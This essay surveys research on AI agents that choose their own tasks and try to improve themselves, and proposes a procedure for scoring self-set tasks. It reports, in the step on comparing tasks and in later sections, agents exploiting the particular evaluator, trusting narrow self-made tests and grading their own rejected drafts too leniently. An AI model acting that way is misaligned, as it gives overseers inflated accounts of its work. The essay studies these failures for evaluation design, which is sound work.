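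Over many runs without a user, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect numbers or squares. Nachkov and colleagues report that it solved its own tasks very well. They attribute the choices to the training data, where such exercises are common. This is plausible because beginners' programming courses often include them, but the study doesn't compare the tasks with the model's training data.

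The agent also set itself the same task more than once, and the reason was often poor record-keeping. Sometimes it forgot to note that it had done a task, or it saved the result without saying what the task had been, and then it proposed the task again. It produced the most varied tasks when the prompt encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. So repetition in this setup is weak evidence of a preference. A tester can check by giving the agent a complete list of its earlier tasks. If it still writes another palindrome checker, forgetting isn't the cause. (In the potion game, the models had their earlier attempts in the prompt, so forgetting is a less likely reason for their repetition.)

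When the user asked for more novel tasks, the agent's next task changed in a sensible way. But the agent didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. An evaluator who looked only at the next task would have concluded that the agent had learned what the user wanted. It would be better to check again five or ten tasks later.

The prompt also had a large effect here. The agent explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

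### What a handful of runs can support

Both studies show that language models will set themselves tasks, and they suggest causes for later experiments to test. They include too few runs to measure how often a model behaves in a particular way. GPT-5 chose a project in all three runs, but a model that chose projects only 37% of the time would do the same in about one of every 20 sets of three runs. Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities in any of the 18 runs, but a model that asked in 15% of runs would produce that result in about one of every 20 sets of 18.

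The results also apply only to 2025 models under one prompt each. Nachkov and colleagues give examples but no counts, and Szeider doesn't mention a second person sorting the runs without knowing which model produced them. Stronger studies would use five or ten differently worded prompts, many more runs, and categories fixed in advance. The result would be much more convincing if Opus still turned to philosophy under a prompt that never mentioned cycles or private notes.

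Neither study could measure whether the task the agent chose achieved anything, because no outcome counted as better than another. Giving the agent a broad aim partly solves this, since the tester can then check whether the agent's work served that aim.

### Choosing how to improve

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself and the improved version carries on the work. In most tests of it, people choose the tasks. For example, *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from AI research, each with a baseline to beat and a hidden test. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This measures how well models improve something that people have chosen for them.

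Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, varied how much of that decision they left to the agent. Each run started with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, in a minimal harness. The agent could rewrite the harness, train the model, or do both, in up to ten rounds of three hours. It worked under one of three kinds of goal:

- The open goal was to improve its capabilities without losing existing ones. The agent had to choose the direction.
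- A directed goal named a broad area, which was reasoning, knowledge or work with tools.
- A benchmark-guided goal named a specific test, and the agent could ask for its scores on that test.

Under the first two, the agent received no benchmark scores and had to find its own evidence of progress. A separate controller accepted any new version that ran properly, whether or not it was better, and that version became the agent. The researchers tested the final versions on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions), AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks), and a sample of 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA.

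| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Work with tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Under the open goal, the agent gained 8 points on GPQA Diamond and lost 4.8 on SimpleQA. Across the four runs in the table, eight scores rose, seven fell and one stayed the same. All four prompts included an instruction to preserve the agent's other capabilities, so each run partly failed to meet its goal.

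Some of these changes are small. The open run gained three correct answers in 90 attempts on AIME and lost three tasks on Terminal-Bench. Its gain on GPQA Diamond is more reliable, with a standard error of at most about 4.6 points, and probably less because both versions answered the same questions. But that figure covers only the error in measuring two finished systems. Qu and colleagues report one run for each goal, and a second run might have taken a different direction.

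The goals were also poor predictors of what improved. The largest gain in mathematics came from the run aimed at tool use, while the reasoning run gained nothing on AIME. The knowledge run improved at factual questions and mathematics but got much worse at science questions. A rising score therefore doesn't show what the agent had decided to work on, so the tester also needs the agent's plan from before the work began. The prompt told the agent to record its hypotheses and local tests in a journal before submitting each new version, and a tester could use that journal for this check.

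More guidance helped on two of the three named tests. The benchmark-guided runs reached 60.0% on AIME and 18.0% on Terminal-Bench, higher than the runs with the corresponding directed goals. On SimpleQA, the benchmark-guided run fell to 65.6%, more than 16 points below its starting score, even though the agent could check its score during the run.

The knowledge run gives the best evidence that an improved version can continue the work. A change to the harness raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. Either gain alone could be due to chance, but the total gain of 6 points is about 2.7 standard errors, even without pairing results by question.

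The researchers also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the agent from outside. Under the open goal, Sol lowered all four scores. Astra raised the GPQA Diamond and AIME scores and lowered the other two, as the agent itself had done. Each improver both chose the changes and made them, so a poor result could come from choosing the wrong changes or from making them badly. A tester could separate these causes by having each model carry out the plan the other wrote.

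### When the agent writes its own test

An agent without benchmark scores has to decide for itself whether it has improved. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. The agent receives a vague goal, such as becoming a better physicist. It has to work out what the goal requires, choose data and training methods, build its own tests, and decide when to use them. The researchers then measure the result on 520 hidden, expert-written questions covering six goals.

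The agents routinely completed the cycle of changing themselves and checking the result, but they often trained on data that didn't fit the goal. They also trusted their own narrow tests, and gains on those tests didn't carry over to the hidden questions. Gains from training the model were rare and unstable, and further work sometimes erased earlier progress. Even the best harness an agent developed scored below Qwen-Agent, which people had built.

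A self-made test can mislead an agent in two ways. Suppose an agent that wants to become a better physicist writes 40 mechanics problems, tries 20 versions of itself on them, and keeps the version with the highest score. If half of the real exam is optics, the agent may have improved at mechanics and still do no better on the optics half. The highest score may also be partly luck. If all 20 versions are equally good and solve 60% of such problems, the best of them will still score about 74% on the 40 problems.

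To tell these apart, the tester can write 40 new mechanics problems. If the score drops back to 60%, the agent picked a version that had scored well by luck. If it stays at 74% while the exam score doesn't change, the agent has improved at something too narrow.

*S3Gym* tests a similar ability in seven text-based games, where agents test themselves and judge the results. Improvement depended heavily on the game and often failed to transfer. An agent could recognize that it had succeeded without learning a method it could reuse.

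### Scoring a self-set task

The following procedure combines these designs but is not an established method. It takes five steps for each task an agent sets itself.

1. **Record the task before the attempt.** The agent writes down what it will do, how anyone could check the result, its estimated chance of success, how much it expects to spend, and why the task serves the goal. It can't edit this entry later. If it changes its mind, it writes a new entry, so that an easier task can't quietly replace a failed one.

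2. **Estimate the difficulty with independent runs.** The tester assigns the recorded task to about ten fresh copies of the agent, with the files and notes that the original had when it chose. She also gives it to a few other agents, so that the estimate doesn't rest on one model's strengths. Ten runs can't separate a 50% success rate from a 60% one, but they can separate trivial tasks from hard ones. If every run fails, she has to check that the task is possible before she calls it hard. She should also check the agent's own test of success, because an agent that plans to "improve the documentation" may count any new page as a success.

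3. **Compare the task with earlier ones.** She looks at the agent's previous tasks and at common exercises, and asks whether an old solution would work with small changes. A different topic isn't enough, and neither is an unusual method. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which studied agents on long AI research tasks, found that when agents departed from standard solutions, they were much more likely to exploit the particular evaluator than to try something novel.

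4. **Test the outcome on held-out tasks.** She chooses these before the run, covering the stated goal and the abilities the agent should preserve, and never shows the agent the results. She counts gains and losses separately, because a net gain of 8 tasks could mean 9 gained and 1 lost, or 30 gained and 22 lost.

5. **Log when the agent stops, and why.** She saves each version along the way, along with the remaining budget and the agent's reason for stopping.

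*Beneath the Surface* (2026) shows why the fourth step needs separate counts. It examined 16 agents whose harnesses had evolved to get higher scores, and every one gained some tasks and lost others. In one case, reliability rose by 5.2 points even though the agent lost ten tasks it had covered before. Some of these changes are due to chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, two runs of the same version will differ by about five gains and five losses. The tester should therefore also rerun the starting version to see how much its results vary between runs.

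The fifth step needs care because time alone is a poor measure of persistence. In RSI-Env, the agent could end a run by reporting that it saw no further justified improvement. Under the open goal, Qwen3.8-27B worked for almost 29 of its 30 hours and submitted one accepted change. GPT-5.6 Sol finished after 1.27 hours with ten accepted versions, apparently having used up its ten rounds at about eight minutes each. Sol seems to have finished early because it submitted changes too hastily, though the hours alone would suggest that it gave up.

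To find out whether an agent stopped too soon, the tester can let a fresh copy continue from where it stopped, with a new budget of the same size. If the held-out score rises clearly, the first agent stopped too soon. If an earlier saved version scores higher than the last one on new held-out tasks, the agent continued too long, as some agents in Aspire did.

For the library's catalog, the tester might collect 100 requests from readers and staff before the agent starts, and then count how many the program can meet before and after each change. Three afternoons could produce these results:

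| Task the agent set itself | Success of ten fresh copies | New for this agent | Requests gained | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an export button | 10 | No | 2 | 0 |
| Make the search tolerate misspelled names | 6 | Yes | 11 | 2 |
| Make the annual report run 50 times faster | 2 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

She should avoid combining the columns into one score. If difficulty and novelty earned points, an agent could collect them by setting itself bizarre tasks that almost nobody can do. The faster report already looks impressive on both, although it met none of the requests.

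### Deciding what was worth doing

The report's zeros have at least two explanations. Perhaps nobody reads the report, or perhaps the staff gave up on it years ago because it took all night to run, and they never thought to ask for a faster one. The held-out requests can't distinguish these cases because they contain only what people had already thought to ask for. An agent scored on them gets credit for doing what its users expect but not for a good idea they didn't have.

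In the RSI-Env results, the open run barely changed the equally weighted average of the four benchmarks, raising it from 53.2% to 54.0%. But someone who wants help with science questions would prefer the new version, while someone who wants quick facts would go back to the old one. Choosing the weights requires a judgment about what matters, which more precise measurement wouldn't settle.

This difficulty is old. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO generated and revised its own rules for solving problems. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, recount the criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules.

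Current agents seem weak at choosing their own tasks. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents worked for up to six days on questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. People set the main question, but the agents had to choose which ideas to pursue. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved the computing time and to notice when a line of work had failed. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Each agent spent less than half its budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

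The agents had also reviewed their own drafts, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to work the experts rejected outright. When outside review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. With only two papers, the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents misjudge their work, but it's a good reason not to let an agent grade the worth of its own task.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. In another part of Szeider's study, all six models read the histories of the 18 runs and rated, from 1 to 10, how much conscious experience the agent had. The average rating ranged from 1.6 to 6.9 depending on which model did the rating. It varied less, from about 2.5 to 7.1, depending on which model had produced the history. Consciousness is much stranger to rate than usefulness, so model judges may agree more when they rate a catalog for usefulness.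 The tester should measure how closely the judges agree with people before relying on them.

For the library, she could show the staff the agent's recorded tasks, mixed with tasks a human programmer proposed under the same instruction, without saying who wrote which. The staff would rate how much they want each one, first from the description and again after using the result. The first rating measures the choice against what the agent could have known at the time, and the second can reveal a good idea that sounded dull. She should report each group's ratings separately. If the catalogers want the faster report and the front desk wants the better search, she can't learn which the agent should have done first by running it more times.
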